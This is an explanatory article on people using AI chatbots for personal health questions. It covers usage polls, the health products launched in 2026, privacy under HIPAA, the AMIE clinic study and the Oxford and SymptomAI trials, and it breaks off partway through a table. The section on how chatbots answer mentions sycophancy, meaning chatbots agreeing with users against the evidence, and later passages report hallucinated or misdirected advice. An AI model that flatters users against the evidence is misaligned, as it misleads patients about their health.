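# Using AI Chatbots for Personal Medical Questions: Benefits, Dangers and the Contrast with Clinical Machine Learning

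## What people ask chatbots about their health, and the two kinds of medical AI

An AI chatbot is a consumer product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers typed messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, then trained further to answer requests. Hundreds of millions of people now ask chatbots about their own health, from what a cholesterol number means to whether a pain can wait until Monday. Most of these products were never tested or approved as medical devices. Medicine also has an older kind of AI that does one job, such as looking for eye disease in a photograph. Researchers have been testing this kind for decades. People call both "medical AI", but they work differently, and good results for one are not evidence that the other is reliable.

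### How many people ask, and what they ask

The largest counts of health questions come from the companies that make the chatbots. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported in January that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT health and wellness questions. By July, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure at more than 300 million. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), another OpenAI document from January, reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about healthcare. Microsoft, in *Introducing Copilot Health*, counted over 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products. Each company decides what counts as a health question, and OpenAI's total includes people building a healthier routine as well as people with a worrying lab result.

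KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March. In the past year, 32% had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). Many search engines now show AI-written summaries, so some of the 68% will have read AI answers without looking for them. Of all adults polled, 27% had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a condition, 19% to explain a test, lab result or diagnosis, 19% to understand or compare treatments, and 16% to help decide whether to seek medical care.

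Speed was the most common motive, with 65% of users calling it a major reason. For 41%, a major reason was wanting to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone. Cost and the lack of a doctor were major reasons for smaller groups. Many users therefore consult a chatbot before deciding whether to seek care, and its answers may affect that decision. Of those who had asked about their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor, but the poll cannot show how many of the others needed to. The figures on motives come from only 458 people and have a margin of error of six percentage points.

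Use is growing. When KFF (2026) polled a different sample in May, 29% of adults said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 32% for a whole year, because it would mean almost nobody had asked only once or twice. The two questions were worded differently, so the results probably support nothing more precise than "about three in ten, and rising". *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC at the University of Chicago, reports the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users.

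Yam (2026) reported in the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that nearly all people who use chatbots for health information find it helpful, and that their reasons for asking include making their own diagnoses and learning more about lab results. In KFF's March poll, 92% of those who had asked chatbots about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied, though only 19% were very satisfied. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because people who could reliably judge the answers would often not need to ask.

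*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) is the best record of what people type to chatbots about their health. The team, from Microsoft AI, analysed more than 500,000 health conversations that people around the world had with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, in January 2026. No researcher read the original conversations. Software removed names and other identifying details, an LLM wrote a short summary of each conversation, and a classifier sorted the conversations into 12 categories that clinician scientists had drawn up.

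Over 40% of the conversations were about general information, such as how a treatment works or what causes a disease. Nearly one in five were about the user's own symptoms, test results or conditions. EMARKETER's *Microsoft launches AI-powered Copilot Health for patient data and insights* splits that share into 11% for symptom questions and 8% for questions about conditions and care. Of the conversations in the symptom category, 32.7% were about a new or unexpected symptom, 14.6% were about a recurring one, and 12.8% were requests for a plain explanation of a lab or imaging result.

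Those requests to explain a result work out to about 1.4% of all the health conversations, while 19% of the adults in KFF's poll had made such a request. The poll counts people rather than conversations, so a person who asks about one blood test in a year counts fully in the poll but adds only one conversation to a log.

The Microsoft team regards one in five as a minimum for personal questions. Somebody who asks how metformin works lands in the general category even if they took their first tablet that morning. Other patterns in the data bear on safety:

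- One in seven of the questions about symptoms and conditions concerned someone else, such as a child, a parent or a partner, so the person typing may not know all the facts.
- Questions about symptoms and emotional health rose in the evening and at night, when most clinics are shut.
- Phones carried mainly personal questions, and desktop computers far more academic work and medical paperwork.

The logs record people's questions, but not whether the answers were right or whether anyone acted on them, and they cover the users of only one product.

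A log also splits a long illness into separate conversations. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, instead asked 25 patients to keep diaries for four weeks and then interviewed them. The patients used LLMs at several points in the same illness to weigh decisions, work out what to tell a clinician, understand medical language and sometimes seek comfort. A group this small can show the range of uses but not how common each one is.

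### The dedicated health products

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users on 7 January 2026. It was a separate area of ChatGPT where people could connect medical records and fitness apps and ask questions about them. On 23 July the company began rolling out a revised version, Health in ChatGPT, to logged-in adults in the United States on free and paid plans. Users no longer have to enter a separate area, because more than 70% of the early group's health conversations had taken place elsewhere in ChatGPT.

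Competitors launched their own health products at the same time. *The health AI agent rush*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dates Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare to 11 January, Amazon's Health AI to 22 January, Microsoft's Copilot Health to 12 March and Perplexity Health to 19 March. Amazon first offered its service to members of One Medical, its chain of clinics, and in March began extending it to its main website and app, aiming to reach all US customers. Copilot Health opened with a waiting list, and Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* now describes it as a preview for adult Microsoft 365 subscribers in the US. Google's Health Coach, which runs on the company's Gemini models and emphasises fitness and sleep, left preview on 19 May as part of a $9.99-a-month subscription.

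The products differ in how close they come to providing medical care. According to *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026), several only explain and interpret, while Amazon's can also book appointments and connect users with a One Medical clinician. At Verily Me, launched in late 2025 by a sister company of Google, licensed providers review users' records and make recommendations.

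OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and Microsoft attaches a similar statement to Copilot Health while inviting users to talk through what their symptoms might mean. This wording matters legally because a product's *intended use*, the medical purpose its maker declares, determines whether and how regulators treat it as a medical device. Even so, Americans told Pew that they use chatbots to make diagnoses. Anyone can also ask the ordinary chatbot a health question without connecting a record or opening a health product.

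### How a chatbot produces an answer

Suppose a woman types that her potassium came back at 5.4 and asks whether this is dangerous. The reply takes shape in four steps.

1. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The text includes more than her question: the company's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, and any file she has attached.
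2. A neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, calculates from all of this a probability for every token that could come next.
3. The program picks one of the likely tokens, usually with a little randomness, and adds it to the text.
4. It repeats the calculation with the longer text, token after token, until the reply is complete.

Training sets the weights. In the first stage, the network predicts the next token across an enormous collection of writing, and each error slightly changes the weights. In the second, people or other programs grade whole answers, and further training makes answers like the highly graded ones more likely. Doctors can take part in this stage. OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians together gave feedback on its models' health answers over 600,000 times. Many current models also write out long intermediate reasoning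 before they reply, and some search the web or read connected records. The network uses all of this as additional text and still produces the final answer one token at a time.

Several features of chatbot advice follow from this procedure. The reply depends on the wording of the question, so a chatbot cannot take account of a symptom the user leaves out, though it can ask about it. The same question can get different answers on different days. The same process produces true and false sentences that read equally well, so a *hallucination*, a fluent statement that is false or invented, is hard to spot. Training on people's approval can also encourage *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user against the evidence.

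The reply can also take any form. For the paper *CARE-BENCH* (2026), Hua, Na and Ayubcha told ChatGPT-5.5 only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The answer began with advice to sit or lie down and sip water, followed by a long list of signs that would call for an ambulance, then common causes, and finally some questions. They thought the situation called for the questions and a brief safety warning, and that a dizzy person might never reach the questions.

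### How a task-specific clinical model produces a score

A *task-specific clinical model* takes one kind of input and gives one kind of output. A typical use is screening for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. A staff member photographs the patient's retina. The software checks that the picture is sharp enough, scales it to a standard size and reads it as a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. A neural network trained on many photographs already graded by eye specialists then turns the grid into a single score between 0 and 1.

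The software then compares the score with a threshold that the developers fixed in advance. If the threshold is 0.5, a photograph that scores 0.73 leads to a referral to an eye specialist, while one that scores 0.2 leads to another routine screening later. The score doesn't depend on anything the patient says, and the same image normally gets the same score until the maker changes the software. The model cannot assess a cough or answer a question about tablets.

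Choosing the threshold involves a medical judgement. If the developers lower it to 0.3, the model catches more diseased eyes but also sends more healthy people to a specialist. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a sight-threatening disease than to cause a needless appointment.

Both kinds of system are machine learning (ML), in which a program's behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to examples rather than from rules somebody wrote. Large language models (LLMs) are one type of ML, but people who contrast "ML" with "LLMs" usually use "ML" to mean task-specific clinical models, including simple risk calculators that combine a patient's age with a few measurements. The main difference is the job a system is given, and an LLM can do a narrow job too. For example, Hua and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a fixed codebook and had it sort every chatbot reply in their test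 into one of four recommended actions. Researchers can count errors directly when the job is fixed and the answer can be checked, but with open-ended advice they must first decide what the advice was.

### Terms for measuring medical advice

This table's examples of sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value all use the same imaginary eye-screening model and the same 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

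| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where | A nurse sends crushing chest pain to the emergency department and a mild cold home |
| Disposition | The course of action that triage recommends | "See a doctor this week" |
| Under-triage | Advising less urgent care than the case needs | Telling a person with signs of a stroke to rest |
| Over-triage | Advising more urgent care than the case needs | Calling an ambulance for a cold |
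| Differential diagnosis | A ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms | For a swollen, painful calf: blood clot, torn muscle, skin infection |
| Top-5 accuracy | The share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first five listed | The list includes the right answer in 80 of 100 cases: 80% |
| Vignette | A written patient case for testing people or models | "A woman of 54 with diabetes has had fever and back pain for two days" |
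| Sensitivity | The share of true cases that a test catches | The model flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease: 90% |
| Specificity | The share of non-cases that a test correctly clears | It clears 810 of the 900 without the disease: 90% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of alarms that are true | It flags 180 people, and 90 of them have the disease: 50% |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right | Of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right |
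| External validation | Testing a model on patients from places or periods it was not built on | Developers build a model on London patients, and researchers test it in Mumbai |

Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is among the people tested, as well as on the test itself. Suppose the same model screens 1,000 people, of whom only 10 have the disease. With a sensitivity of 90%, it detects 9 of them. With a specificity of 90%, it also raises false alarms for 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of its 108 alarms are true, or one in twelve, compared with one in two before. People who ask about a symptom at home are on the whole less ill than people in a hospital, so the same warning will more often be false for them, whether it comes from a chatbot or a screening model.

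Vignettes have a different flaw. A traditional vignette gives the complete case at the start, whereas real people often begin with one vague sentence and add details when prompted. Hua and colleagues therefore reveal many of their cases in stages and judge the advice at each one. In their dizziness example, weakness on one side of the body would make emergency care the right advice. If the person had skipped a meal, recovered quickly and had no warning signs, self-care at home might still be right.

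## Understanding results and preparing for an appointment

People can use a chatbot to explain a blood test, put a scan report into plain words, summarise years of records or prepare for a visit, and still leave the medical decision to a doctor. The doctor may then catch a mistake before anyone acts on it, a check that is missing when people diagnose themselves at home. This depends on the patient keeping the appointment and the doctor finding out what the chatbot wrote.

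### Explaining a result in plain language

Specialists write lab and scan reports for other clinicians. A radiologist who calls a gallbladder "unremarkable" means it looks normal, and one who "cannot exclude" a small fracture means the image does not settle the question. An LLM is well suited to translating such phrases because the text to explain is already in the conversation. Working out what a finding means for one person is harder because it depends on the person's age, medicines, earlier results and why the doctor ordered the test, most of which the report usually leaves out.

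A plain-language version can also be accurate but leave out something important. Suppose a scan report describes a 6 mm nodule in the lung, probably benign, and recommends another scan in 12 months. "You have a small spot on your lung that is probably harmless" is accurate and easy to read, but it omits the follow-up scan, the one thing the patient has to do. Researchers can measure a text's reading level, have clinicians check it against the original, or quiz patients on what the result means and what happens next. The sentence about the nodule would do well on reading level, and only a check for omissions or a quiz would reveal that the follow-up scan is missing.

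Systems built for health still make similar mistakes. Diaz (2026), in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reported on a study in *Nature* of Google's personal health agent. The agent did better than Gemini on personal health tasks, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. Such a gap does not always lead to harm.

Newer models probably explain results better than the ones researchers tested in 2025. OpenAI reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its test of difficult health tasks. The company works with physicians to write the standards for a good answer. These scores measure the quality of the answers, but a patient may still misunderstand a good answer.

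### The AMIE clinic study

Google's research system AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, interviews patients by text. Its earlier tests used patient actors, and in one of them Google compared AMIE's disease-management plans with those of primary care doctors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, between April and November 2025. The preprint came out in March 2026, and *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the journal version in October.

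AMIE was much like an ordinary chatbot in that it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, with no extra medical training. It followed detailed instructions to work through the stages of a medical interview while keeping a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a note of what it still needed to ask. After 50 chats the team switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow.

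Each patient had already booked an urgent appointment, and clinic staff had decided that it was not an emergency. The study then ran as follows:

1. Up to five days before the appointment, the patient chatted with AMIE on a laptop or desktop computer. AMIE took a history, repeated its understanding so that the patient could correct it, and listed possible diagnoses. It also suggested next steps to discuss with the doctor if the patient wanted them.
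2. A physician watched the whole chat through a shared screen, ready to stop it. Afterwards the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.
3. The clinic sent the transcript and a summary to the doctor who was due to see the patient.
4. Eight weeks after the visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart and agreed on a final diagnosis.

Of the 114 patients who started the chat, 100 finished it. Twelve dropped out because of technical failures or departures from the protocol. The other two had booked their appointments for another reason but wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental health concern, which the study excluded.

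The preprint's headline figure of 100 patients includes everyone who finished a chat. Accounts of the published paper give the figure as 98, the number who also attended the appointment, and the preprint's own analysis uses the same 98. One of the other two patients was outside Massachusetts on the day of her video visit, so state law prevented it. The other had recovered. Both later saw their doctors, and neither came to harm.

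The supervising physicians were to stop a chat if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, the chat caused serious distress, its advice could do clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. According to the preprint, they stopped none of the 100 chats but stepped in during three. One physician asked more about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports a higher count for the published version, in which physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. "Corrected or added to" is a broader category, which may explain part of the difference. A chat could contain mistakes and still count as safe, and these patients had a physician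 on hand to correct them.

AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 55 of the 98 cases (56%). The final diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 73 cases and among its first seven in 88 (90%). These counts include suggestions that were very close but not exact. A patient who remembered only the top suggestion would have gone into the appointment with the wrong diagnosis in mind nearly half the time.

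The accuracy figures may also be somewhat generous. In 52 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement, with no test to confirm it. The clinic had sent AMIE's list to the treating doctors before the visits, so the list may have influenced some of the diagnoses used to score it. Accuracy was still high in the 46 cases confirmed by a test, though a little lower than in the rest.

Physicians rated AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses and plans for further tests, treatment and follow-up, without being told which came from the AI. The raters found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, though with only 98 cases this does not prove that the two were equal. They rated the doctors' plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective.

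Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) write in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that they had expected this. The doctors could examine the patient and read the medical record, whereas AMIE had only the chat. A system with less information has to consider more possible diagnoses, and ruling them out takes more tests. A chatbot that is asked which tests to request is likely to suggest more than a doctor would for the same reason.

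The doctors had an advantage in this comparison because they could read AMIE's transcript before making their own plans. The blinding was also imperfect. Raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about seven in ten of their guesses were correct.

The doctors mostly found the transcripts useful. They returned 60 surveys, but had no chance to read the material in 16 cases. In the other 44, they rated it helpful for preparing 33 times and somewhat harmful once. In interviews, doctors described spending less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them. That is probably the best argument for using a chatbot before an appointment, and it doesn't depend on the chatbot getting the diagnosis right.

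Patients rated AMIE highly for listening and for explaining conditions and treatments. Some doctors thought these patients arrived with a better understanding of their problem, but the team did not test the patients' understanding. Fewer than half of the patients felt AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy.

The study had a single arm, meaning that every patient used AMIE and there was no comparison group. It therefore cannot show that the chats led to better visits or better health. It took place at one hospital and left out several groups:

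- people who were pregnant or had a mental health complaint
- people who needed emergency care, so nobody learned whether AMIE would have sent them to hospital
- people whose main language was not English
- people who had only a phone

Participants were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, and they knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed their behavior. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work and employs many of the authors. The biggest difference from ordinary use is the supervision, since at home nobody checks the conversation as it happens and the doctor sees it only if the patient brings it along.

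### What connected records add, and how they mislead

Several consumer products can now read their users' medical records, which AMIE could not do for its patients. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* lists the sources users can connect: Apple Health, its Android counterpart Health Connect, the patient portals of supported American providers, One Medical, and Function Health. When OpenAI launched its first health product in January, it obtained hospital records through a partner, b.well.

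The main benefit of connecting medical records to a chatbot is that it can compare new results with old ones. A man's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, might come back at 1.2 mg/dL, which many laboratories consider normal. If it was 0.8 a year earlier, the rise is worth asking about. A chatbot given only the new result is likely to call it normal, while one with access to the old results can point out the change. Connected records also supply details that people forget to type. In Benton (2026), *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, Jordan Dale, the hospital's chief medical information officer, attributes many poor answers to omitted context.

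Records also contain errors, however. OpenAI warns users that a medicine may stay on the list after they stop taking it. A record can also lack important information, such as a supplement from the supermarket, a test at a hospital the user has not connected, or an unrecorded family history. The chatbot cannot detect these errors and gaps on its own. People who connect their records may also check less, because they assume the chatbot already has all the relevant information.

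Users can review the conditions and medicines ChatGPT has imported, delete those that no longer apply and add what is missing. This is worth doing before asking the first question. By default, ChatGPT also asks permission each time before using the connected information, which gives the user another chance to consider whether the record is right.

### Privacy after the upload

The main American health privacy law, HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act), protects a record according to who holds it. Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* explains that HIPAA applies to hospitals, health plans, medical practices and the companies that handle data for them, but not to the makers of consumer AI products. The 21st Century Cures Act gives patients the right to send their records to an outside app. When they do, HIPAA still covers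 the hospital's copy but not the app's. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) noted that OpenAI does not describe ChatGPT Health as HIPAA compliant.

The Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies that deceive customers about privacy, and some states, including Washington, have their own laws on consumer health data. But American users depend heavily on the company's own policy, which can change. In the European Union, the general data protection law covers chatbot companies too and gives health data extra protection.

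In July, OpenAI promised not to train its models on connected medical records, or on conversations that used them, whatever setting the user had chosen. It revised its *Health Privacy Notice* on 19 November. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, reported that the company may now use those conversations to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. OpenAI still rules out training its foundation models on the connected records themselves, but this gives less protection than it seems to, because a conversation about a lab result will usually repeat the result.

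The "Improve the model for everyone" setting, under Data Controls, controls this. It is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and turning it off applies to all of a user's chats. If a user disconnects a hospital account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but any data that has already appeared in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. ChatGPT can also store memories from health conversations unless the user turns memory off or uses a temporary chat.

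People can avoid part of the problem by sharing less. A chatbot does not need a name, date of birth, address or patient number to explain a blood test, so users can crop these out of a screenshot or type in the results by hand.

### Working through a potassium result of 5.4

For example, a 58-year-old woman feels well but has a potassium result of 5.4 mmol/L, slightly above her laboratory's normal range of 3.5 to 5.1. She sees her doctor next week. She takes lisinopril for blood pressure, and her record still lists spironolactone, which she stopped taking in the spring. Both drugs can raise potassium.

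High potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, so if she has palpitations, chest pain, fainting or new muscle weakness, she should seek urgent care without waiting to consult a chatbot. High potassium often causes no symptoms, so she could have a problem even if she feels well. She should call the clinic now and ask how soon she needs a repeat test, especially as she takes a drug that can raise potassium.

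With that call made, she can use the chatbot to understand the result. The answer will be more useful if she supplies:

- the exact figure, the unit, the laboratory's range and the date
- earlier potassium results, and the kidney results from the same blood sample
- any comment from the laboratory about the quality of the sample
- everything she takes now, including painkillers, supplements and salt substitutes, many of which contain potassium
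- what she has stopped taking, and when
- her medical conditions and any symptoms

If she asks "Is this dangerous?", she is likely to get a general answer. She could instead ask the chatbot to question her about any missing information before it explains the result, as AMIE questioned its patients. Then she could ask what might cause such a reading, why the number might be wrong, and which facts about her would change the explanation.

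A good reply would mention that red blood cells sometimes burst in the sample and release potassium, which makes the reading falsely high. It would also cover her kidneys, the lisinopril and any salt substitute. A poor reply might attribute the result to the spironolactone. This would sound plausible and fit her record, but she hasn't taken the drug for months, and the mistake could distract her from the real cause. If the reply suggests stopping the lisinopril, she should ask her doctor or pharmacist and keep taking the tablets unless one of them tells her to stop.

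Next she should check the figure, unit and range the chatbot gave against the laboratory report, and the medicines it named against the boxes in her cupboard. A pharmacist can confirm which of the medicines affect potassium. If the chatbot has compared the new result with old ones, she should check those against their original reports too, since a wrong date or a misread number would create a false trend.

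One page of notes is enough for the appointment. It should list the potassium results with their dates, the medicines she actually takes, and her questions: whether the repeat test confirmed the result, whether the lisinopril or her diet could explain it, and whether she needs to change anything. She can also bring the chat, as Dale asks his patients to do.

The order in which she presents all this may matter. Seugling describes an argument in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. The physicians who supervised AMIE worried that a doctor might settle too early on a diagnosis the AI had suggested. She can lower that risk by starting with the results and the list of medicines, and mentioning the chatbot's explanation only after the doctor has given their own.

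## Working out what might be wrong from symptoms

A person who asks a chatbot what is causing a symptom has often had no examination or test for it, so the model has only the person's description to go on. The person has to mention the details that matter and then recognise the right suggestion in the reply. Two large studies from 2026 tested chatbots on this task with members of the public. In one, chatbot users did worse than people who mostly searched the web, while in the other a chatbot did better than doctors.

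### Symptom checkers before LLMs

Long before ChatGPT, websites and apps offered to work out what was wrong with people. A typical symptom checker asks for the main complaint, then asks a series of set questions and compares the answers with a stored list of conditions. It can't use details that its questions don't cover.

Symptom checkers were often wrong. In 2015, Semigran and colleagues tested 23 of them in 770 evaluations using standard cases. The checkers got the diagnosis right in 34% of the evaluations, according to the 2019 review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*. The same team also compared the checkers with physicians on 43 vignettes. The physicians listed the right diagnosis first in 72.1% of cases and in their top three in 84.3%, while the checkers had it in their top three in only 51.2%.

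Later tests gave no better results. A 2022 review, *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, covered nine studies of diagnosis, in which the checkers put the right condition first in 19% to 38% of cases and among their first three suggestions in 33% to 58%. Accuracy also varied widely between products. In one comparison of eight, the best was right 48% of the time and the worst 18%. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* mentions researchers who tested four checkers on eye problems in 2018 and again in 2020 and saw no improvement.

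At least one of these products has since added an LLM. In 2025, visitors to Symptomate, a free public symptom checker, could choose between its old questionnaire and a conversation with the LLM. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* counted 116,890 completed sessions there in 28 weeks.

LLMs do far better on written cases. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini on 50 vignettes designed for evaluating symptom checkers, and its first five suggestions included the right diagnosis in 91.5% of them. Allowing five guesses instead of three makes the test easier, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

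### The Oxford trial

In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Oxford, published a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reported what happened when ordinary people had to pass on the facts of a case themselves.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The conditions behind the scenarios ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. Every scenario also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which details mattered. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The team counted any condition on these four doctors' combined list as relevant.

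The 1,298 participants were adults in the UK, recruited to resemble the national population. The team randomly assigned each of them to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named all the conditions they considered relevant to that choice.

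The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly, with no person in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | 47% |
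| Model alone picks the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | |
| Participant picks the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

The control group's figures in the table come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They mentioned one in only 66% to 73% when participants used them for the same cases, most likely because the participants had not given them enough information.

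An even larger loss came after the chatbot replied. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, so in roughly half or more of the conversations where the chatbot had mentioned one, the participant left it out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct, which made choosing well difficult. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

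Some of this loss may come from how people fill in forms. A participant could have understood that a brain bleed was possible and still written only "bad headache". But the control group answered the same question, and 47% of them named a relevant condition, compared with about a third of the chatbot users (an odds ratio of 1.76). The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions on the doctors' lists.

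The chatbots made no significant difference to what people decided to do. Across all the groups, 43.0% of choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Every group tended to choose less urgent care than the case needed. Working alone, the models were much worse at choosing the right course of action than at diagnosis, and did so in only 56.3% of cases.

People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, although their results did not justify this.

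### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One person whose scenario described gallstones never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which can point to gallstones.

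The chatbots made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the chatbot started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that had little to do with the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In another conversation, the chatbot gave a participant in the UK part of an American phone number and told them to call Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line.

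Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest anything else. Two seem to have judged the advice by its tone, and one of them said the AI "seemed pretty confident". Others handled the chatbot well. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, one participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

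*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The New York Times, 2026) describes two people who were given the same headache scenario, sent GPT-4o very similar messages and got opposite advice. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. The first reply suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room, fluids and perhaps a painkiller. The second recommended going to an emergency room because of a possible brain haemorrhage or meningitis. The second reply was right, because the scenario was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill.

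"Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told the newspaper. Here the word was "suddenly", which only the second person used. A headache that reaches full force within seconds or minutes is a classic sign of this kind of bleed, so a doctor who heard the first description would have asked how quickly the pain came on. GPT-4o didn't ask, even though a severe headache with a stiff neck was already worrying. One pair of messages isn't enough to prove that the word made the difference, since a chatbot's answers also vary by chance.

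### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often cite medical exam scores as evidence that a model knows medicine. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used set drawn from medical licensing exams. The models usually beat the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were a poor guide to how well people did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

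Simulated patients are a cheaper alternative to human volunteers. The team told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and let it consult each of the three models. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the rate for real participants. How well they named conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well people did. Their results were also far more uniform than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right disposition either every time or never.

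*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) calls the difference between a prepared case and a patient's first message the "preformulation gap". It proposes testing that first contact separately, such as by checking whether the model asks the key questions before it answers. This seems right, though the Oxford figures suggest a test should also check what the person remembers or accepts at the end.

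### How far the Oxford results reach

The team collected its data between August and October 2024, so the models are more than two years old. Participants also worked from scripted symptoms, receiving £2.25 each to imagine an illness they had read about. Somebody in real pain might describe it better, because they know without looking it up whether it came on suddenly. But they may also be frightened, feverish or confused, and they have no text to consult.

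The comparison with web search is also dated. AI summaries were not yet common in search results in 2024, but a control group today would often see them.

In the trial, chatbot users identified fewer relevant conditions than people who used ordinary sources, and the two groups made similarly poor choices about care. The team could not measure harm because no participant actually had the condition in the scenario. The results therefore support a narrower claim than that of Rebecca Payne, one of the doctors on the team, who warned in a statement from the University of Oxford (2026) that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous".

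### SymptomAI and the chatbot that leads the interview

Between June 2025 and April 2026, Google's SymptomAI study invited Fitbit users in the United States to describe their own symptoms to a research chatbot in the Fitbit app (Breda and colleagues). The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast general-purpose model. About 40,000 people enrolled, and 13,917 of them completed at least one conversation.

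The team randomly assigned each person to one of five interviewing styles, which differed only in the written instructions that the model received.

| Style | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|
| Base | Answered as Gemini normally would, but only about health |
| Fixed questions | Worked through a set list of questions that doctors ask about a new symptom |
| Flexible questions | Covered the same ground in its own words and skipped what didn't apply |
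| Dynamic, live updates | Chose its own questions and showed its five best guesses after each reply |
| Dynamic, final list | Chose its own questions and gave its guesses only at the end |

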